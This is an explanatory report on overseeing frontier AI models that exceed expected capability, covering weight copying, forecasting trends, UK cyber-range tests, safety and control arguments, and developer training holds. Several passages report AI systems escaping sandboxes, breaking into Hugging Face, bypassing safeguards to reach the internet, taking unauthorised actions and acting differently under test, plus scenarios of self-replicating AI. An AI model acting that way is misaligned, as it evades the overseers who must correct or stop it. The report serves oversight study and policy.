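# Oversight of AI systems that exceed expected capability, including after copying and deployment

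## What counts as exceeding expectations, and where copies of a system can be

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes discover that a system can do more than they forecast or tested for. They may discover this during training, in the first weeks of public use, or years later. Oversight means noticing the unexpected ability, restricting the system while people study it, opening the findings to review, and correcting or withdrawing the system if the ability proves dangerous. Most proposals concern *frontier models*, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

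Overseeing AI systems is hard because nobody can tell what a model can do from its design, and because anyone who has a model can copy it like any other computer file.

### What a model is, and what a copy is

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model to acquire its abilities instead of writing them as instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the process. A network of simple processing nodes works through billions or trillions of examples, and when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the nodes. Those strengths are the model's *weights*. Further training then refines the model for particular uses. The finished weights are a very long list of numbers, and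 anyone with the list and suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or pass it on.

An *instance* is one running session of a model. Many instances can run from a single set of weights, so closing one leaves the others and the weights in place. In most products, the model is part of a larger *system*, which may also include a chat window, content filters, memory or web access. An *agent* is a system that uses tools such as web access to pursue a goal with little or no human help.

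Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying or running a finished one costs a small fraction of that. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues concluded in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that many more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one.

A *hosted model* stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers use it over a network. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights for anyone to download. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that puts someone else's model to use. *Permissions* are the actions the deployed system may take without asking, such as running code, spending money or using the internet.

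### What an expectation rests on

A developer's expectation about a model may be a forecast, a test result, or a safety argument that assumes the model is too weak to do serious harm.

Forecasts of a model's capabilities extrapolate from earlier models. Anderljung and colleagues write that general performance has tended to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but that particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, have appeared abruptly. Other researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or an effect of how people measured the skills. If they are an effect of measurement, better measures may improve forecasts, but a developer whose forecast missed a skill is unprepared for it either way.

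It is much easier for tests to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, gives the example of a hundred tests designed to catch a model lying. A single lie would show that the model can lie, but a hundred honest answers would show only that it did not lie in those scenarios. Even if the hundred were a random sample of real use, a clean result would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with lies in about 3 percent of conversations, or 30,000 in a million. Test results also depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Weak elicitation produces a low score, which then becomes the expectation.

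The third form of expectation appears in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one built on an *inability argument*, the claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a procedure in which a red team, playing the attacker, lists ways that users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs harmless "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out the attacks either. Developers train the model on human demonstrations of those tasks, and if it still fails, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability.

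That inference holds only if the training is good enough to bring out the ability if it is there, nobody adds the ability later, and the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers. *Safety Cases* therefore recommends a margin of safety, a demonstrated gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. The argument will also stop working as systems become more capable. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the abilities that the argument is meant to rule out.

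The same work compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. On an inability argument, the robber is an infant, who is incapable of the theft. On a *control argument*, the robber is in jail, meaning that monitoring and restrictions prevent the harm. An inability argument should hold even if the developer publishes the weights and drops every restriction, but a control argument requires the weights to be secured. If a developer loses control of some copies and then learns that the system is capable of the harm, it can monitor and restrict only the copies it still holds.

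### New abilities, higher levels and unexpected tendencies

An *unexpected capability* is an ability, or a level of ability, above what the developer's forecasts or tests had indicated. The term is relative to what people believed about a model, so the model's overall strength does not determine whether it has any unexpected capabilities. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, stated in advance, at which a developer or a law requires specified safeguards. Crossing one need not be unexpected, because a developer can predict it and prepare.

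Sometimes the ability is new, as when a larger model answers questions in a language its predecessor could not handle. A known ability can also prove stronger than anyone had measured, even if the weights have not changed. Users found that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and access to a calculator or a search engine raises performance again. Anderljung and colleagues call such additions *post-deployment enhancements*. Because of them, a model that matched its developer's expectations at release can exceed them a year later.

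A surprise may also concern a model's *propensity*, meaning what it is inclined to do with abilities it already has. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had further trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. The distinction between ability and propensity affects the remedy, because retraining can make a model refuse a dangerous request while leaving the underlying ability in the weights. Someone who later obtains the weights may be able to revive that ability.

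### The three problems of 2023

Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, AI companies and policy institutes argued that frontier models raise three regulatory problems. The *unexpected capabilities problem* is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, in development and after release. The *deployment safety problem* is that developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from causing harm, since users keep finding new ways around its safeguards. The *proliferation problem* is that models spread fast through open release, theft or imitation by competitors.

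The first problem makes the other two worse. Developers design safeguards against the dangers they know about, so an undiscovered ability may have no safeguard at all. The effect on proliferation is even worse, because a developer decides how closely to guard a model based on how dangerous it believes the model is. If it underestimates the danger, it may publish the weights or protect them too lightly against theft, and learn only afterwards that it should have kept them private.

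It then matters a great deal whether a capability is discovered before or after the model is copied. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Discovery can take far longer. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. That was a harmless fault rather than a dangerous skill, and Anderljung and colleagues caution that their examples of rapid spread are not necessarily typical. Still, if copying takes a week and discovery takes years, a model can spread long before anyone understands it.

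Abilities can also spread without the weights. An outside group matched AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, about two years after its announcement. *Distillation*, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, costs less. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. They later took the result offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code for replicating it stayed public. Such an imitation doesn't change when the developer of the original model corrects or withdraws it.

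### Four situations of a copy

Where a copy is located determines who can act if an unexpected capability is discovered late. The table separates four situations, which can overlap. For example, a developer may run a model internally, host it for customers and publish its weights in the same month.

| Situation | Who can observe the system | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
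| **Inside the developer** | Staff, and any outsiders the developer admits | The developer | The developer |
| **Hosted and used by others** | The developer sees traffic on its servers; users see the answers they receive | The developer; customers within limits, if it offers them further training | The developer or its cloud partners |
| **Run by a deployer with its own permissions** | The deployer sees actions and effects; the developer sees at most the requests that reach its servers | The deployer sets tools and permissions; whoever holds the weights can alter the model | The deployer, for its own instances; the developer too, if it hosts the model |
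| **Weights in someone else's hands** | Each holder, for its own copies | Each holder | Each holder, for its own copies; nobody, for all of them |

A developer has the most control over copies that stay on its own systems, but outsiders know the least about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what those systems can do, yet they need that information to know what to demand. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility, which it labels speculative, that companies run internal systems under fewer safety constraints than public ones.

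In a December 2026 case, the public had no access to unreleased AI models and depended on the developer's account of what they had done. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that unreleased versions of Claude had produced new results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One result was an algorithm that would in theory beat earlier quantum methods, though only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's security. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported a separate statement from US agencies that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Geller's *Cybersecurity experts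 urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

When a developer hosts a model for others to use, many more people observe how it behaves. According to CFG, ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of its release, and they tried prompts that its engineers had never considered. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can respond when someone finds a risk by making a *deployment correction*, a change to a released model's access, abilities or uses, up to full withdrawal.

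Once a deployer sets an AI system's permissions, the developer and the deployer each know and control only part of what it does. The developer may see a request for a piece of code but not what the code does inside the deployer's network. The deployer sees the effects but usually cannot inspect the weights, and by adding tools it may create a combination that nobody tested. Bengio and colleagues list logging, filtering, flagging unusual activity and shutting the system down among the deployer's options. They add that human approval of each action is often impractical, because decisions come too quickly and people tend to trust automated systems too much. If the deployer runs downloaded weights, the developer cannot monitor the system or intervene.

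Developers lose central control of a model once other people have its weights. Hosting websites can delete the model, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall copies that people have already saved, and a determined holder can train the safeguards away. Weights usually reach other people through open release, but they can also leak, as LLaMA's did. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. In principle, AI systems could also hold copies themselves. One scenario in *Safety Cases* has AI systems surviving and replicating on the internet while earning money to support themselves. Overseers would then depend heavily on *corrigibility*, a system's disposition to let its legitimate overseers correct it or shut it down.

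For that scenario, *Safety Cases* treats a system as likely to be safe if it cannot replicate on its own, or if its weights are secure and its developer monitors its actions on the server well enough. If the system unexpectedly proved able to replicate, its safety would depend on the second condition, which a developer cannot meet after the weights have left its control. Other forms of oversight also have preconditions. A *hold*, a period in which a developer stops or restricts training, internal use or release so that people can study a system, requires someone with the power to stop the system. Review requires access, and a legal order requires a recipient able to comply. Which kinds of oversight remain possible at each step from the developer's own servers to a copy that the developer can no longer reach?

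## How unexpected capability is detected

Someone has to notice an unexpected ability before anyone can restrict, review or correct the system because of it. The developer therefore forecasts how capable its next model will be and sets a capability threshold. Because its tests are imprecise and run only at intervals, it also sets an alarm level some way below the threshold. The gap between the two is the *margin*. During training, and again before release, testers elicit the best performance they can from the model and compare the score with the forecast and the alarm level. A model can score far above the forecast and still be harmless, but such a score shows that the developer's forecasts are too low, and the margin depends on those forecasts.

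### From test scores to a trend

A forecast needs a scale that covers models released years apart. A single *benchmark*, a fixed set of scored test tasks, rarely lasts long enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores can barely rise further.

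The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by joining many benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the calculation, which borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

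A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59 percent on the one with a slope of 0.08 and 72 percent on the one with a slope of 0.21. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, and gives a range of plausible values for each model. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Developers can apply the method to models that outsiders have never seen. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary by hugobowne, says that Anthropic did so in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

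A *time horizon* has more intuitive units. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are therefore the time a person would need, and the agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the horizon is not a sharp boundary. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

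### How to calculate a departure from the trend

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 14 points a year, the best score would have reached 161.7 ten months later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a plausible range of 159.3 to 165.8, so it was on trend. A forecaster still using the 6-point rate would have expected 155.0, which is 7.5 points below the actual score. Epoch fitted the 14-point rate to data that include Claude Fable 5, so this example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test the forecast. The scores predate a change in the index's statistical model, which Epoch AI's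 *Our latest work* dates to 4 November 2026.

After a surprise, the forecaster has to decide whether one model was unusual or the trend has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight candidate curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, measured its error in predicting models over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted best on three of four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

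The fourth measure, a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on their successes. Progress may have been slower in other fields. Where the acceleration is clear, Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 on its index and October 2024 on METR's time horizon, but nobody could have estimated the new rate until several later models had appeared.

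Expert forecasts haven't reliably given earlier warning. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median AI expert said 2030, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In a later study by the institute, most experts expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. When researchers ran the test, they found that an existing model already matched such a team. These few questions aren't a full record of expert judgment, but the virology error is particularly serious because the experts were wrong about what models could already do.

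Benchmark trends can also overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than these trends imply. He writes that the length of tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its data on how long humans take comes from a small, biased sample. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

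These criticisms are strong reasons not to use the trend to predict when AI will automate research or office work. They matter less when the dangerous activity is itself a task with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer network.

### How wide the margin has to be

If an ability doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in *t* months. METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Newsroom America gives a more recent figure of four months. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though it corrected an error in its calculations that March.

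Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a horizon of 20 hours and its alarm at 10, and tests every six months. Its latest model has a horizon of just under 10 hours, so there is no alarm. The table shows what the developer would find at the next test.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Horizon at the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 28 hours |
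| 89 days | 4.1 times | 41 hours |

At the old rate, the next test triggers the alarm before the developer reaches the threshold. With a four-month doubling time, the developer crosses the threshold after four months and finds out two months later. With an 89-day doubling time, it crosses after three months and is at twice the threshold by the next test. To keep testing every six months, it would have to lower the alarm to about 7 hours for the four-month doubling time and below 5 hours for the 89-day one, or it could test more often. The rate may also change. Newsroom America reports that METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic in November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there.

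This calculation assumes exact measurements. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. A developer with a 20-hour threshold could not have told from that result whether the model had crossed it.

### The UK's cyber measurements

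The best-documented case of a trend failing comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two more models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then substantially exceeded both trends. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released it only to a restricted group.

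In these tests, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained target systems. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. To keep results comparable, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write. Leaving out any one model moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

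The test showed that both new models were well above the trend, but it was too easy to show how far above. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it always solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an attacker must complete many steps in sequence. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10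 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI declined to say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, or when AI would reach any particular capability threshold. It also declined to say how the results would carry over to well-defended networks, because its test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts.

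Later tests have partly filled that last gap. AISI built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, so the results measure the ability in the weights, which detection needs to establish, and not what the public can get the models to do.

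### How tests miss an ability

The ceiling AISI ran into is a general problem. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even after METR's November update, the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Testers can write harder tasks, but skilled people must also spend days on each new long task to provide a human time for comparison.

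Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because a low score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. METR tries to reduce this problem by working on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. It uses them to choose a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether any apparent success came from exploiting the scoring.

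Tracking a trend requires different tests from checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testers need consistent conditions to compare models over time, and AISI accepts that its token limit and simple scaffold understate what models can do. To check a threshold, they need to test the model with the strongest setup a determined user could arrange. A developer that compares its threshold with a score from the trend series will overestimate how far the model is from crossing it.

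Testers can also miss an ability by testing a different version of the model. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, and only the later one could complete Cooling Tower. Outside testers also don't evaluate every model. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and in its May 2026 update it had no published result for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so their scores may not show how they would behave in ordinary use.

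### Gains after release

Even a thorough test before release covers only the techniques known at the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) made the first systematic estimate of how much later techniques add. It reviewed five kinds: tools, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and ways of generating new training data. Because each kind helps with different tasks, the paper converted the improvements into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement.

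Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some of more than 20. The further training they involved typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training run. These figures come from published results rather than new experiments, and the models reviewed are now old. But the low cost matters for oversight because it lets many people besides the developer improve a model.

A more recent measurement shows how much extra computation alone can increase capability. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used METR's method to test cyber abilities, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. When it raised the token limit from two million to ten million, the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon grew by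 a factor of 3.4 with no change to the weights. The study found that cyber horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain from the higher limit equaled about ten months of progress. A gain of that size would also exceed the factor-of-two margin in the earlier example without any new training.

AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens in its ranges and expects they would still improve with more. Newer models benefit the most from larger budgets, so a test with a fixed token limit will understate each generation's capability by more than it did the previous one's.

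A developer that hosts its model can test it again whenever a new technique appears, and can cap how much computation each customer uses. It has no such control over published weights. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI said its tests may slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it had not tuned them for the tasks. Anyone who downloads such a model can tune it for as long as they like, and need not tell the developer what they find.

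### Are sudden jumps real?

Margins work only if abilities grow steadily enough for a test to catch them before they cross the threshold. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists many abilities that apparently did not grow steadily. It calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities arrive like this, a model could go from far below the alarm level to above the threshold between one test and the next.

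*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that sudden jumps in capability usually result from how a test is scored. If a test gives credit only for an entirely correct ten-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time will succeed on about 0.1 percent of questions. At 70 percent per digit it succeeds on 3 percent, and at 90 percent per digit on 35 percent. The model's skill improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The paper found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on one large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When arithmetic answers were given partial credit, the jumps largely disappeared.

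The scoring rule probably explains many of the jumps in the original list, but it does not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their overall prediction error during training fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The one-off jump that Epoch found with reasoning models came with a change in how developers trained and ran their models, so no extrapolation from the size of earlier models would have predicted it. A developer therefore can't assume that finer scoring will always give it warning.

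AISI's ranges show that counting the steps a model completes can reveal a growing ability before the model can finish an attack. Before Mythos Preview, the best model on The Last Ones was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times. A count of completed attacks would have shown no sign of the ability before Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps. It makes sense to define the threshold by completed attacks because they do the damage, but a rise in the number of steps should trigger an alarm, since it begins while there is still time to act.

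## Holding a system back while it is studied

When a test sets off an alarm, a hold gives the developer time to find out what the system can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. A hold needs a trigger, a list of what stops, a list of exceptions, and a rule about who can end it and on what evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back several times in 2026, and they were much clearer about what they had stopped than about what would let them start again.

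### What stops and what carries on

A hold on release keeps a model from the public while staff continue to use and train it. That may be enough if the danger comes from customers, such as criminals who would use the model to break into networks. It does little if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, because a system can attack outside computers from within a company. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

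A hold on internal use reduces that danger and also keeps the model from helping to build its successor. A hold on training stops the model's abilities from growing, but the latest saved weights remain on the developer's servers, where someone could still run or steal them. None of these holds affects copies outside the developer's control.

Researchers still need to run a model during a hold in order to study it. The evidence for ending the hold should match the reason for starting it. If the model is too capable for its safeguards, the developer needs to show that stronger safeguards withstand attack. If the model misbehaved, the developer needs to find the cause and show that the behaviour has stopped, which is harder if the model can tell when it is being tested.

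### Promises to halt

Developers first promised holds in advance and tied them to capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the policy required, regardless of what competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under that condition, a pause is least likely when competition is closest, which is also when a developer is most tempted to neglect safety.

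The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved AISI's hardest cyber range, was a test case for this rule. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations,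 with restrictions on its cyber abilities. Reaching the Critical level therefore led to a partial hold and stricter conditions but did not delay the model's release for long, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the conditions.

The rule may change. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it addresses were still theoretical.

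### The holds of 2026

The table lists the main holds between August and November, with the reasons the companies gave.

| Date in 2026 | What the developer held back | Stated reason | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 August** | OpenAI: internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stronger controls | Possible Critical cyber ability | Capability |
| **Announced 18 August** | OpenAI: some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that type | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Behaviour |
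| **Disclosed 31 August** | Anthropic: training of some unreleased models for several weeks | Models had taken unauthorised actions | Behaviour |
| **September** | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had bypassed safeguards to reach the internet | Behaviour |
| **Reported 28 September** | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Behaviour |
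| **Announced 30 November** | Anthropic: *pretraining* of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | More time for security and alignment; no incident | Precaution |
| **Announced 30 November** | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse needed first | Capability |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever earns a high score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they behaved in ways the company did not intend. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI's expanded monitoring used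 about 20 percent as much computation as running the monitored models. *Path to Astra* reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August.

On 19 August Axios reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later the company disclosed that it had paused some training too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traced the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old job, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

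OpenAI stopped more work in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes a series of breaches. In one, an agent exploited a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, and others involved government websites. In a later OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". When the essay appeared on 30 November, Webtekno still did not know whether the pause had ended. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covered the separate decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

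Anthropic's steps in the autumn were more deliberate. It delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, began moving over 100 more, and now requires its most sensitive models to run on computers that few people can access.

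Four of the seven holds in the table followed bad behaviour, and a capability threshold alone would not have triggered them. A developer can try to train bad behaviour out of a model and then continue. Retraining tends to leave abilities in the weights, so after a hold for high capability, the developer needs safeguards for as long as the model is in use.

The two causes also make each other worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the Hugging Face attack did little damage, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar motives might take over much of the internet's computing equipment. If he is right, a developer should treat misbehaviour by a weak model as a reason to delay a stronger one.

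### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Developers already use AI to help build AI. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems build more capable successors, which then build the next ones. Amodei distinguishes AI assistance from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks today's models cannot do that but may be able to soon.

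For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security research during that time, once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposes a legal speed limit as one of five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for any much more capable model, with safety work exempt and a qualified agency able to extend the wait. Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

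A simple calculation shows how much such a wait could slow development. Suppose a developer needs *T* days to build a successor once it can use its newest model, and has to wait *W* days before using it. Each generation takes *T + W* days, so the number of generations in a year is

generations per year = 365 / (T + W)

| Days needed to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
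|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's wait reduces the number of generations by about a fifth if each successor takes 60 days to build, and by more than half if each takes 10 days. A fixed wait therefore has more effect as AI research speeds up, which is when people most need the time. Even if a model could build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow no more than 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

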